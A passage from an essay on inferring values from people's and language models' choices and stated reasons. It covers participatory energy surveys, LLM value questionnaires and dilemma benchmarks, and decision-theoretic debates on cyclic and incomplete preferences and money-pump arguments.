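A model's fit is stronger evidence when the model could have fitted few other sequences. If Ines's choices depend only on whether it is raining, any given weather record allows only four sequences, because she has one choice for wet days and one for dry days. Each additional context doubles the number. The rule that she serves the lower value is also restrictive, even if the observer can choose the starting levels, the losses and the gains. Once the levels have settled, the rule excludes only two of the sixteen possible sequences over four Saturdays (two visits followed by two outings, and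 the reverse), but over twenty Saturdays it allows only 944 sequences, less than one in a thousand. Fitting her behaviour is therefore meaningful evidence for the rule. The same fit would be much weaker evidence for a model with ten values and a separate gain for every action.

The order of choices can distinguish a pattern from noise when the totals can't. Three people might each visit their parents on ten Saturdays out of twenty. Ines alternates, so she changes what she does 19 times. The second person flips a coin each week and changes 9.5 times on average. The third loses interest in novelty halfway through and visits her parents every Saturday from then on, so she changes once. Twenty coin flips would produce 19 changes about once in 520,000 tries, and at most one change about once in 26,000.

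If an agent's priorities really depend on context, dividing the data by context should improve predictions more than an arbitrary division would. Suppose the driver chooses the faster way of driving on 16 of 20 highway trips and 6 of 20 trips in town. Giving each context its own probability makes her choices about 200 times more likely than using one probability for all forty trips. Dividing the same trips into odd and even dates might give 12 of 20 and 10 of 20, which would still improve the fit by a factor of about 1.2. Almost any division improves the fit a little, and an observer who tries hundreds of them will probably find one that looks impressive by chance. Successfully predicting new trips using contexts chosen in advance would be better evidence. If the dependence is real, her preference should also switch back each time she returns to the highway.

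The best test for value states is to change a level without involving the agent's choices. If Ines's parents come to stay for a week, her tradition level should rise even though she didn't choose to visit them, and she should go somewhere new the following Saturday even if it was her parents' turn. If such visits never affected what she did next, the observer would have good reason to doubt that the hidden levels were real.

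### Judging alignment over a longer period

Tzeng and Dignum argue that alignment with a value is long-term, because people often make short-term compromises but tend to return to their values later. In their example, an employee values honesty and transparency, but her manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. An observer who judged this act by itself would underestimate how much she values transparency. Cranefield and colleagues point out that someone trying to lose weight can eat cake on his birthday without being inconsistent. He may still show his concern for health that day by walking to the shop for the cake instead of driving.

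How an agent acts after a compromise is useful evidence of its values, because someone who cared little about a value would have no particular reason to make up for neglecting it. If the employee tells the client everything as soon as the negotiations end, she probably didn't stay silent out of indifference. Ines's two visits in a row are evidence of the same kind.

But the period needs a limit. If the employee could return to transparency at any time, no amount of secrecy would count as evidence against her commitment to it. The observer should therefore decide in advance how soon she should tell the client, for example before the client signs.

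Some values also can't be averaged over time. Missing one visit to one's parents may not matter if the next comes soon, but a client who signs a bad contract for lack of information may be unable to get out of it. Osman and d'Inverno allow properties to apply to actions as well as to their outcomes, and give the example of a rule that lying is never acceptable. If the employee's rule is never to withhold information from a client, she breaks it during the negotiations, however open she is afterwards.

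## When stated values and choices disagree, in people and in language models

The employee who withheld information from a client could remove much of the doubt about her values by explaining why she did it. If she says her manager told her to keep quiet, an observer can attribute her silence to conformity rather than indifference to transparency, but still has to decide how far to believe her.

### What a written reason adds, and how it can mislead

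When two values always rise and fall together, a person's choices show only their combined weight, but the person can name one of them in a written reason. In the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân, residents could give points to a plan for the municipality to take the lead because they wanted someone in charge, expected it to save money, or hoped it would protect the landscape. A resident who writes that somebody has to take charge provides evidence about leadership that her points could not.

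The reason a resident gives for her choice may still be wrong. Liscio and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If that is true of choices about energy policy, her explanation shows which values she thinks justify her choice, and those may not be the values that produced it.

People may also misstate their values to look good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. For example, a homeowner who fears that wind turbines will lower the price of her house might say she objects to them because they would spoil the landscape. Unlike someone who rationalises, she knows her real reason, so she might give it in an anonymous survey.

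Some values seem too obvious to mention. Hardly anyone wants to waste public money, so a resident may explain why she supports a plan without mentioning cost, even if she would drop it as soon as it became expensive. An observer who assumes that people don't care about what they leave out will underestimate the values that nearly everyone shares.

### Reconciling points with reasons

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for estimating a person's values when their choices and explanations point to different ones. The methods give priority to the explanations because, on Scheffler's view, valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning it shows in the reasons people weigh. The paper's example is Alice, who values online privacy but may still share a photo of her conference talk because she wants recognition.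 She could do that and still value privacy, but if she never treated privacy as a reason for doing anything, she probably wouldn't value it.

The study used the answers to the energy survey, which ran in April and May 2020. Four annotators read the explanations and agreed on a list of 18 values. The study kept the five values that the annotators marked at least 250 times each. A value counted as relevant to an option if the annotators found it in at least 20 explanations of that option.

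| Option | Average points | Relevant values |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | All five |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | All five |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness, leadership, cooperation |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation |
| Energy storage | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination |
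| Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation |

The simplest method uses only the points. For each value, it adds up the points a resident gave to the options that value is relevant to, then ranks her values by their totals. If she supports only the first two options, all five values get the same total. Cost-effectiveness always comes first or joint first, whatever she chooses, because it is relevant to every option.

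Another simple method ignores the points and counts how often a resident's explanations mention each value. The remaining methods combine the points and the explanations. One uses the explanations to break ties, and another uses them to correct the list of values relevant to each option. If a resident's points rank cost above leadership but she explains her choice of an option only by leadership, the latter method treats cost as irrelevant to that choice and recalculates her ranking.

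Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead and 40 to large-scale generation. She explains only the first choice, writing that somebody has to take charge.

| Value | Total from points | Total after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

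Leadership and self-determination now tie for first, and the tie-breaking method puts leadership ahead because she mentioned it. Self-determination comes second even though she wants somebody else to take charge, because the correction removes only values that had ranked above leadership. Cost-effectiveness drops from joint first to joint last only because she didn't mention it, so the method would be wrong about anyone who cares about value for money but doesn't mention it.

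The last method compares a resident's explanations with each other. If she explains one option by leadership and another by self-determination, the method treats self-determination as irrelevant to the first option and leadership as irrelevant to the second. This removes the apparent contradiction, but she may have been torn between the two values when she considered both options.

### The measured gain

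To test the methods, two evaluators read residents' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each resident. They made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after Siebert and colleagues discarded those answered "I do not know". Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of all three reconciling methods matched them 3.31 times as often as the points alone did. Counting mentions and correcting the relevant values also worked well on their own. On its own, the method that compares explanations with each other did slightly worse than the points.

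The gain probably overstates how much the explanations reveal. The points-only method was a weak baseline, since it put cost-effectiveness first for everyone. Siebert and colleagues also selected the comparisons from cases in which the methods disagreed, which makes the differences between them look larger. The evaluators had read the explanations, which gave an advantage to methods that used them. The result is good evidence that these methods interpret a resident's words roughly as another reader would, but the residents themselves never said whether the rankings were right.

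Even the two readers often disagreed. They gave the same answer in 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, or 45%. Their published agreement score implies that chance would produce about 27%. One likely reason for the disagreement is that people say which values matter to them but not how much of one they would give up for another. Points and other choices are better evidence of that, if the options make people trade one value against the other.

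### Asking people about inconsistencies

In a follow-up journal article (2025), Liscio and colleagues propose asking people about inconsistencies instead of resolving them by rule. A program may have misread a resident's explanation, or the inconsistency may be genuine, for instance because she had a different idea of which values a policy serves or failed to act on her values. She can correct a misreading. If the program read her explanation correctly, she can reflect, change her points or add reasons.

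Since many people won't have time for this, the system starts with those whose points and explanations give the most different rankings. Liscio and colleagues tested this order of questioning on the existing survey, without new interviews. They trained a program to recognise values in 3,229 explanations. Whenever the system selected a resident, the program received the annotators' labels for her explanations, as if she had supplied them.

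Starting with the most inconsistent residents worked about as well as standard strategies, such as starting with the texts the program was least sure about, both for recognising values and for estimating people's rankings. If the ranking from points nearly always puts cost-effectiveness first, as in the earlier study, a large inconsistency may reflect a fault in that ranking and be poor evidence about the resident.

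The test doesn't show whether real conversations would help. A resident could explain something that the annotators' labels can't capture, such as whether she left out cost because it was irrelevant or because it was obvious. But the conversation could also change her mind, and the values the system learned might then differ from those behind her original choice.

### Trade-offs in online comments

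People also give verdicts and reasons together outside surveys. On one Reddit forum, users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and others reply with a verdict and comments. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, collected 18,669 verdicts from the eight most active commenters and tried to predict what each would say about other quarrels.

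The system, SOLAR, uses a language model to list the values that conflict in each quarrel and identify which ones the commenter favoured. It groups similar values into 111 clusters. For a new quarrel, SOLAR finds the commenter's five past comments that involved the most similar trade-offs and gives them to the language model GPT-4o, which predicts the verdict. The table shows how well GPT-4o predicted verdicts with this and other selections of comments, on a measure that weights both verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100. A quarrel counts as controversial if the majority verdict had less than 70% support.

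| Comments given to GPT-4o | All quarrels | Controversial quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by random people | 72.17 | 52.65 |
| Random comments by the same person | 74.99 | 55.40 |
| Comments on similar quarrels | 76.78 | 55.66 |
| The same, but including different verdicts | 77.43 | 57.45 |
| Comments involving similar Schwartz values | 75.81 | 55.00 |
| Comments involving similar trade-offs (SOLAR) | 78.06 | 60.63 |

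GPT-4o scored 72.17 with no relevant information about the person, probably because many quarrels have an answer that most people would give. SOLAR's lead of 0.63 over the next best selection could be chance, since the test covered only about 5,600 verdicts. Its lead over the other selections was larger on controversial quarrels, where knowing the individual should matter more. But a smaller language model that Lee and Goldwasser trained separately on each person's verdicts scored 59.95 on these quarrels, almost as high as SOLAR.

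Schwartz's ten values were less useful than the unsorted comments on similar quarrels. Lee and Goldwasser suspect the values are too abstract. Two people can both put benevolence first and still disagree about whether a man may ask his girlfriend to leave their flat for his poker night.

SOLAR may be more useful for explaining verdicts than for predicting them. It shows that one commenter put respect for boundaries ahead of social expectations 90% of the time, while another did so only 45% of the time. A third put personal autonomy ahead of most other values but behind respect for authority. Commenters who favoured one value also tended to favour values with similar meanings. However, a language model inferred these values from the comments, and Lee and Goldwasser acknowledge that they still need to check them, ideally by asking the commenters.

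### Questionnaires for language models

Researchers can also try to infer the values of language models, which learn from human text and are then trained further to answer as assistants. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, finds that models' questionnaire answers favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement, but that these answers frequently diverge from the values the models express in open-ended conversation.

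In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether such answers reproduce the value circle. They gave a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five kinds of instruction. For each set of answers, Rozen and colleagues correlated the nineteen values, mapped them, and compared the map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. A difference of 0 would mean a perfect match.

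| Instruction | Difference from the human map |
|---|---|
| Answer the questionnaire | 0.42–0.92 |
| Answer as a person with a given name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Answer as a person of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Answer as a character the model has made up | 0.22–0.58 |
| Answer as a person who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

With no role to play, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. Only the inconsistent answers support this conclusion. Correlations between values require differences between respondents, so giving one person the same questionnaire 300 times wouldn't produce a circular pattern either.

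The match was closest when the prompt named a value, for instance by asking the model to answer as someone who cares about obeying all rules and laws. The named value then received the highest score, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and values on the opposite side scored low. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the scores followed a smooth wave around the circle.

A wave like this is enough to produce the circle of correlations. Suppose that when the instruction names a value at angle *t*, a value at angle *a* gets the score cos(*a* − *t*). If the named values are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between two values at angles *a* and *b* is

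cos(*a* − *b*)

For nineteen evenly spaced values, this gives 0.95 for neighbours and nearly −1 for values on opposite sides. The result therefore shows that the models can work out a person's other values from one of them, as a novelist can for a character whose values she doesn't share.

### Stated priorities and forced choices

A model's choices may reveal more about its own priorities. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' questionnaire answers with their responses to dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The dilemmas came from 36 templates based on twelve pairs of opposed values. One involved a government plan to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed a value, using a six-point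 scale. The table shows the largest consistent changes in a value's relative priority between the questionnaire and the dilemmas.

| Value | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

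These changes don't match the values' positions on the circle. Tradition and conformity are close neighbours but moved in opposite directions, as did benevolence and universalism. Tradition and self-direction are opposed, but both rose. The pattern may partly reflect the particular stories used, since each value appeared in at most nine of the 36 templates, but tradition and conformity were set against the same three opposing values.

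The models' priorities changed again when they were instructed to make an immediate, binding choice. Security rose in all ten models and conformity in eight, while tradition fell in nine. An observer would have expected the models to protect tradition after seeing only the first set of dilemmas, but to give it up after seeing only the urgent ones.

How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers it may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The models first compared pairs of values in the abstract, then made choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The study ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

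When the models had to pick a side every time, agreement between their stated rankings and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, agreement rose for most models, and Llama's reached about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues explain that neutral answers filter out weak preferences, so the stated ranking depends on comparisons in which the model has a stronger preference. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them.

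This last result doesn't necessarily mean the models contradicted themselves. The rankings left out neutral answers, and some models gave few other answers. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that answered neutrally to 90% of them would leave only 12 definite comparisons, fewer than the 15 needed to connect all sixteen values. "Depends" may also be an accurate answer, as it would be for the driver whose priorities differ between the highway and the town.

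Mahajan and colleagues then told each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. But when Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern every decision, that value became the top priority in all 20 tests. A single overriding value is probably easier to apply than a ranking of sixteen, which doesn't specify how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

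### Models acting as agents

A model that uses tools to carry out a task reveals its priorities through a series of actions. *Agent-ValueBench* tested 14 models on 4,335 such tasks. Unlike most dilemmas for chatbots, these tasks don't openly state the conflict between values, so a model has less opportunity to give a textbook answer. Psychologists checked each task, and another language model scored the actions on each of the two competing values.

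The models resembled each other closely. Among Schwartz's values, the highest average scores were 6.93 for security, 6.80 for self-direction and 6.49 for universalism. The lowest were 4.96 for hedonism, 5.00 for stimulation and 5.23 for benevolence. The low score for benevolence is surprising, since models favour it in questionnaires and favoured it even more in Zhang and colleagues' dilemmas. The grounding could explain the difference, because benevolence concerns people one is close to, and a model updating a company's records has no friends or family to look after.

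Four of the models also showed markedly different priorities when they answered the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agents. Changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, also had a large effect. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values with a basic harness and second with one called OpenClaw. Across three models tested with four harnesses, 74% of the scores varied by more than one point and 26% by more than two. A company that chose a model for its priorities could therefore change those priorities just by switching harnesses.

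### Organised priorities or patterns in human text

When a language model's answers to a values questionnaire form the same circle as people's answers, its priorities may be organised like a person's, or it may only have learned which values people tend to write about together. The questionnaire alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the circle can appear even when nobody answers the questions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, 2025) used language models to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing these lists recovered much of the human value structure and accounted for 55% of the variation in how similar the values were in human data.

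The same finding raises the possibility that part of the human circle comes from the similar wording of questions about neighbouring values. But for people there is also experimental evidence. When Maio and colleagues changed how important one set of values was to people, the importance of compatible and opposed values changed too. The models' response to a named value looks similar, but they were instructed to play a person with that value, so a good mimic would pass the test as well as a model with organised priorities.

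A more informative test is whether a model resists instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked their ten models to criticise each value. All ten still judged universalism and self-direction favourably or neutrally on balance, but became critical of power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, conformity and tradition. This fits the circle fairly well, since universalism and self-direction are neighbours and power and achievement are opposite universalism. But human writing also praises universalism far more than power, so a model that had only absorbed these attitudes could respond the same way.

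Actions in tasks that don't name the values are better evidence. Switching to the OpenClaw harness increased conformity in all three models that *Agent-ValueBench* compared. Stimulation is opposed to conformity on the circle, so it should have fallen if the models' priorities followed the circle. It fell in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but rose from 4.62 to 5.93 in Kimi K2.5. Three models and two values are too few for a conclusion, and the harness may have affected each value separately.

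Rozen and colleagues suggest examining models at successive stages of training to see whether coherent value profiles come from the initial training text or from later training as an assistant. That would show where the coherence came from, but not whether it guides what a model does. Priorities learned entirely from human text could still be organised, just as a person's values can be her own even though she learned them from her parents.

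A closer counterpart to Maio and colleagues' experiments would be to train a model to favour security in tasks that never mention it, then observe how the model chooses between other values. If the model also became more conforming and less willing to try something new in unrelated tasks, an observer could use the circle to predict its behaviour. If only its choices about security changed, the observer would have to measure each of its values separately.

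## Whether conflicting values have one consistent ranking

Measuring the values of a person or a language model can reveal a ranking of options only if the person or model has one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make such a ranking part of their definition of a value system. But an agent whose values conflict may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or may have no settled preference between some options.

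### Consistent choices and consistent values

Preferences form a ranking if they are transitive and complete. They are transitive if an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and if the same holds for indifference. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Both conditions concern preferences between options, not the values behind them. An agent whose values inherently conflict can still have consistent preferences, like the legislator who always sides with the free market over regulation. Values can also produce cyclic preferences without inherently conflicting.

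Suppose that Vera is comparing three jobs:

| Job | Security | Stimulation | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three jobs, A, B and C, and she values security, stimulation and benevolence. She can tell which job is better on each value, but not how much the differences matter, so she prefers whichever job is better on two of the three values. B beats A on stimulation and benevolence, A beats C on security and stimulation, and C beats B on security and benevolence. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but if she is offered all three jobs, she can't use this rule to choose, because for each job there is another she prefers.

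An observer who fits weights to her choices will misunderstand her. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, her three preferences require

- B over A: −2*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ ≥ 0
- A over C: *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2*w*₃ ≥ 0
- C over B: *w*₁ − 2*w*₂ + *w*₃ ≥ 0

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so each must be zero, which happens only if the weights are equal. The observer would conclude that Vera is indifferent between all three jobs, although she has a definite preference in every pair.

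An agent with only two values can have circular preferences if small differences on one of them don't affect its choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She wants to limit her sugar intake and can't taste a difference of one lump, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she likes sweet coffee, so she prefers three to one. The clinician who ignored small differences in need had circular preferences for a similar reason.

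Some apparent cycles disappear once the observer describes the options fully. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He isn't necessarily inconsistent, because staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. The observer sees a cycle because courage is missing from their list of values. But an observer who describes options finely enough can make any choices look consistent, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

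### Cyclic choices in experiments

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) drew on an experiment in which people compared hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Some participants' choices were circular. May argued that such evidence counts against utility theory even as a rough description of people's preferences in many economic situations.

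Circular choices can also come from mistakes. Suppose that everyone in an experiment has a consistent ranking of three options but picks the wrong one from any pair with probability *e*. Someone's choices form a cycle if she errs only when comparing her best option with her worst, or if she errs on both of the other pairs and not on that one. The probability is

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

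If people err 20% of the time, 16% of them will make circular choices. The true figure would probably be lower, since people seldom confuse their best option with their worst. Still, circular choices by a minority of people are weak evidence against a consistent ranking unless the researcher can rule out mistakes.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that were likely to produce cycles of preference. For example, suppose each lottery pays one of three equally likely amounts: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three pay 5 on average, but the first pays more than the second in five of the nine combinations, and the second beats the third, and the third the first, equally often. Someone who prefers the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second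 to the third, and the third to the first. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations that combined consistent preferences with noise.

*Identifying nontransitive preferences* uses response times, which can reveal a preference when choices alone are too noisy. Its analysis of two existing datasets of choices between lotteries found some violations of transitivity that no combination of consistent preferences and noise could explain, so some people seem to have circular preferences. It is much less clear how often conflicts between values such as security and benevolence cause them, because choosing between lotteries is a rather different task.

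### The argument for a single ranking

Many theorists nevertheless expect a rational agent to have a single ranking, because an agent without one can lose by its own standards. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has to choose, so it must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.
2. Cyclic or incomplete preferences can lead an agent, through choices it finds acceptable, to a sure loss.
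3. A rational agent would not have preferences that expose it to a sure loss.
4. So a rational agent acts as if it had one utility function.

An agent suffers a sure loss when it ends up with something worse than it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, a professor has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because the extra prestige is worth slightly less pay, and he prefers his original contract to the associate professorship for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges he has his original contract and $60 less.

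The professor could have escaped if he had known what was coming. He would have taken the assistant professorship and refused the next exchange, because he could see that it led back to the start. But Gustafsson describes another series of offers that defeats foresight. Suppose Vera already has job A and knows that she will receive the following offers, one at a time, until she accepts one:

| Offer | What she ends up with if she refuses | Her decision |
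|---|---|---|
| First: a slightly worse version of A, scoring 2.9 on security | C | Accept |
| Second: job C | B | Accept |
| Third: job B | A | Accept |

The table's reasoning starts with the last offer. She would accept the third offer because she prefers B to A. She would therefore accept C at the second offer, to avoid ending up with B. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with C. The worse version of A still beats C on security and stimulation, so she accepts it, although she could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

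This is a good argument that something is wrong with circular preferences, but it doesn't show that real people lack them. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such an exploiter, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. That makes sense for a theory of what rationality requires, but an observer wants to know what Vera actually prefers, and she could keep her circular preferences for life if nobody exploits them.

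### Having to choose without having a preference

The first premise is mistaken because a person can choose an option without preferring it. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that someone who picks arbitrarily between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap, in which neither option is at least as good as the other for her.

Slightly improving one of two options can help distinguish indifference between them from the lack of a ranking. If someone is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, adding a dollar to one settles the choice. Suppose instead that she must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and can't say that she prefers either. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle the choice, though it would if she were indifferent.

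Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies the small-improvement argument to a career in law and a career in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. Raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 improves the legal career, but does not make it clearly better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career the better of the two.

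Conflicting values can easily leave gaps in a ranking. Suppose law scores 8 for money and 4 for interest, and philosophy scores 4 and 8. A woman thinks money should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, but her values don't determine the weight any more precisely. At 40%, philosophy wins by 6.4 to 5.6, and at 60% law wins by the same margin. Adding 0.1 to law's score for money doesn't put it ahead at 40%, because law needs to gain more than 2 points to win at every weight she accepts.

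This is close to how Isaac Levi understands such cases. According to Chang, philosophers who share his view see an unresolved conflict between the considerations that matter, in which "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all admissible verdicts. This woman would then have no single true weight on money for an observer to find. More choices could show that her weight ranges from 40% to 60%, but a program built to fit a single weight would probably estimate one near the middle and treat the rest of her behaviour as noise. The small-improvement test only partly guards against this mistake, because someone who is indifferent but chooses noisily will also respond only slightly to a small raise.

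### Unknown, incomparable or on a par

Someone could object that one career is better for her and she just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is less plausible. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste the taster could be missing.

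A sceptic could accept this and still say that we don't know which career is better, since nobody has the same authority about careers. Chang replies that careful people often conclude that neither option is better, rather than remaining unsure which is. For instance, a hiring committee might study two philosophers' work in depth and conclude that neither shows more talent. Anyone who thinks that all such judgements are wrong must explain why the mistake is so common. This reply seems right, but the taste example is more convincing, and it is also the least like a conflict between security and freedom.

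If neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good, most philosophers would call them incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, then Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

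Chang's argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) contends that the argument depends on vagueness, because "is comparable with" has no sharp boundary. Chang anticipated this objection, but Elson thinks her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

The dispute matters for whether a choice between the two careers can be justified. Chang believes that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable, so this one could be justified if the careers are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. The dispute matters less for an observer, because in either case giving each career a single number can't represent how the woman sees them. One number would have to be larger, or the two would have to be equal.

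### Avoiding loss with incomplete preferences

The second premise is that a gap exposes her to a sure loss. Suppose she has the legal career and someone offers her the philosophical one in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. She is then offered a return to law at a slightly lower salary. She doesn't prefer philosophy to that either, so she may accept again, which leaves her back in law with less money.

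Unlike Vera, she doesn't have to make these exchanges. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she won't accept law at a lower salary after giving it up at the full one.

The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. This would force her to act against her preferences only if she also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. Both remaining options would be worse than A, and because she foresaw the offers, she would have kept A.

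Vera has no such protection. The rule would save her job only by making her refuse B at the last offer, even though she prefers B to A.

Gustafsson does have a series of offers that forces a loss on the woman with incomplete preferences, if she ignores what she has already refused. She starts with law, knows all the offers in advance, and can accept only one:

1. Law with one pay cut
2. Law with two pay cuts
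3. Philosophy
4. Philosophy with one pay cut

She might accept the fourth offer, philosophy with a pay cut, because she doesn't prefer law to it. Refusing the third offer, philosophy at full salary, therefore risks a pay cut and can't lead to anything she prefers, so she would accept it. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between law with two pay cuts and philosophy at full salary, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer, law with one pay cut, therefore risks a second pay cut and can't lead to anything she prefers, so she accepts it, although she could have kept her full salary.

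Thornley's rule breaks this chain. If she has refused law with one pay cut, she won't accept law with two, and if she has refused philosophy, she won't accept a worse version of it. So she can safely refuse the first offer.

The remaining disagreement is about whether options that are no longer available should affect a choice. Gustafsson says they should not, because an option the agent has already given up is a sunk cost. That would be a strong reply if the rule made her sacrifice something she prefers, but the rule applies only when her preferences don't settle the choice. She then needs some other way to decide, and a rule that prevents losses seems at least as good as tossing a coin.

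Thornley's guarantee may be harder to keep when outcomes are uncertain. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it accepts the modest principle that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. If Doody is right, an agent with incomplete preferences might have to give up either this principle or the transitivity that the rule relies on.

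The values of someone who follows the rule will also be hard to infer. A woman who has given up law at full salary will refuse to return to it for a lower one, while another with the same values who started in philosophy might accept the same lower-paid law job. An observer who didn't know their histories would wrongly conclude that they weigh money differently.

### From avoiding loss to one utility function

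If incomplete preferences are reasonable, much of the remaining argument weakens too. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions behind expected utility theory assume completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* likewise argues that the sure-loss argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* disputed this conclusion, finding completeness quite reasonable and challenging Thornley to describe a highly capable and economically useful system without it. The challenge is fair because the essay is mainly about predicting future AI systems. It has less force against the claim that a person can reasonably have gaps in their preferences, since the woman considering two careers could be very capable.

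Even a complete and transitive ranking may not fit a single utility function, for example if it gives strict priority to a value measured on a continuous scale. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Her preferences violate continuity, which expected utility theory also requires. Gustafsson concedes that his case against such preferences is only "almost a money-pump argument". The argument for a single utility function is therefore weaker for people who refuse to trade one value for any amount of another.

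Avoiding losses also doesn't tell anyone which ranking to have. Vera can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, which gives her three possible rankings:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over B | B, A, C |
| A over C | C, B, A |
| B over A | A, C, B |

All three rankings protect her equally well, and each puts a different job first. Anyone choosing one for her needs some other basis for it.

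### Synthesis by higher-order preferences

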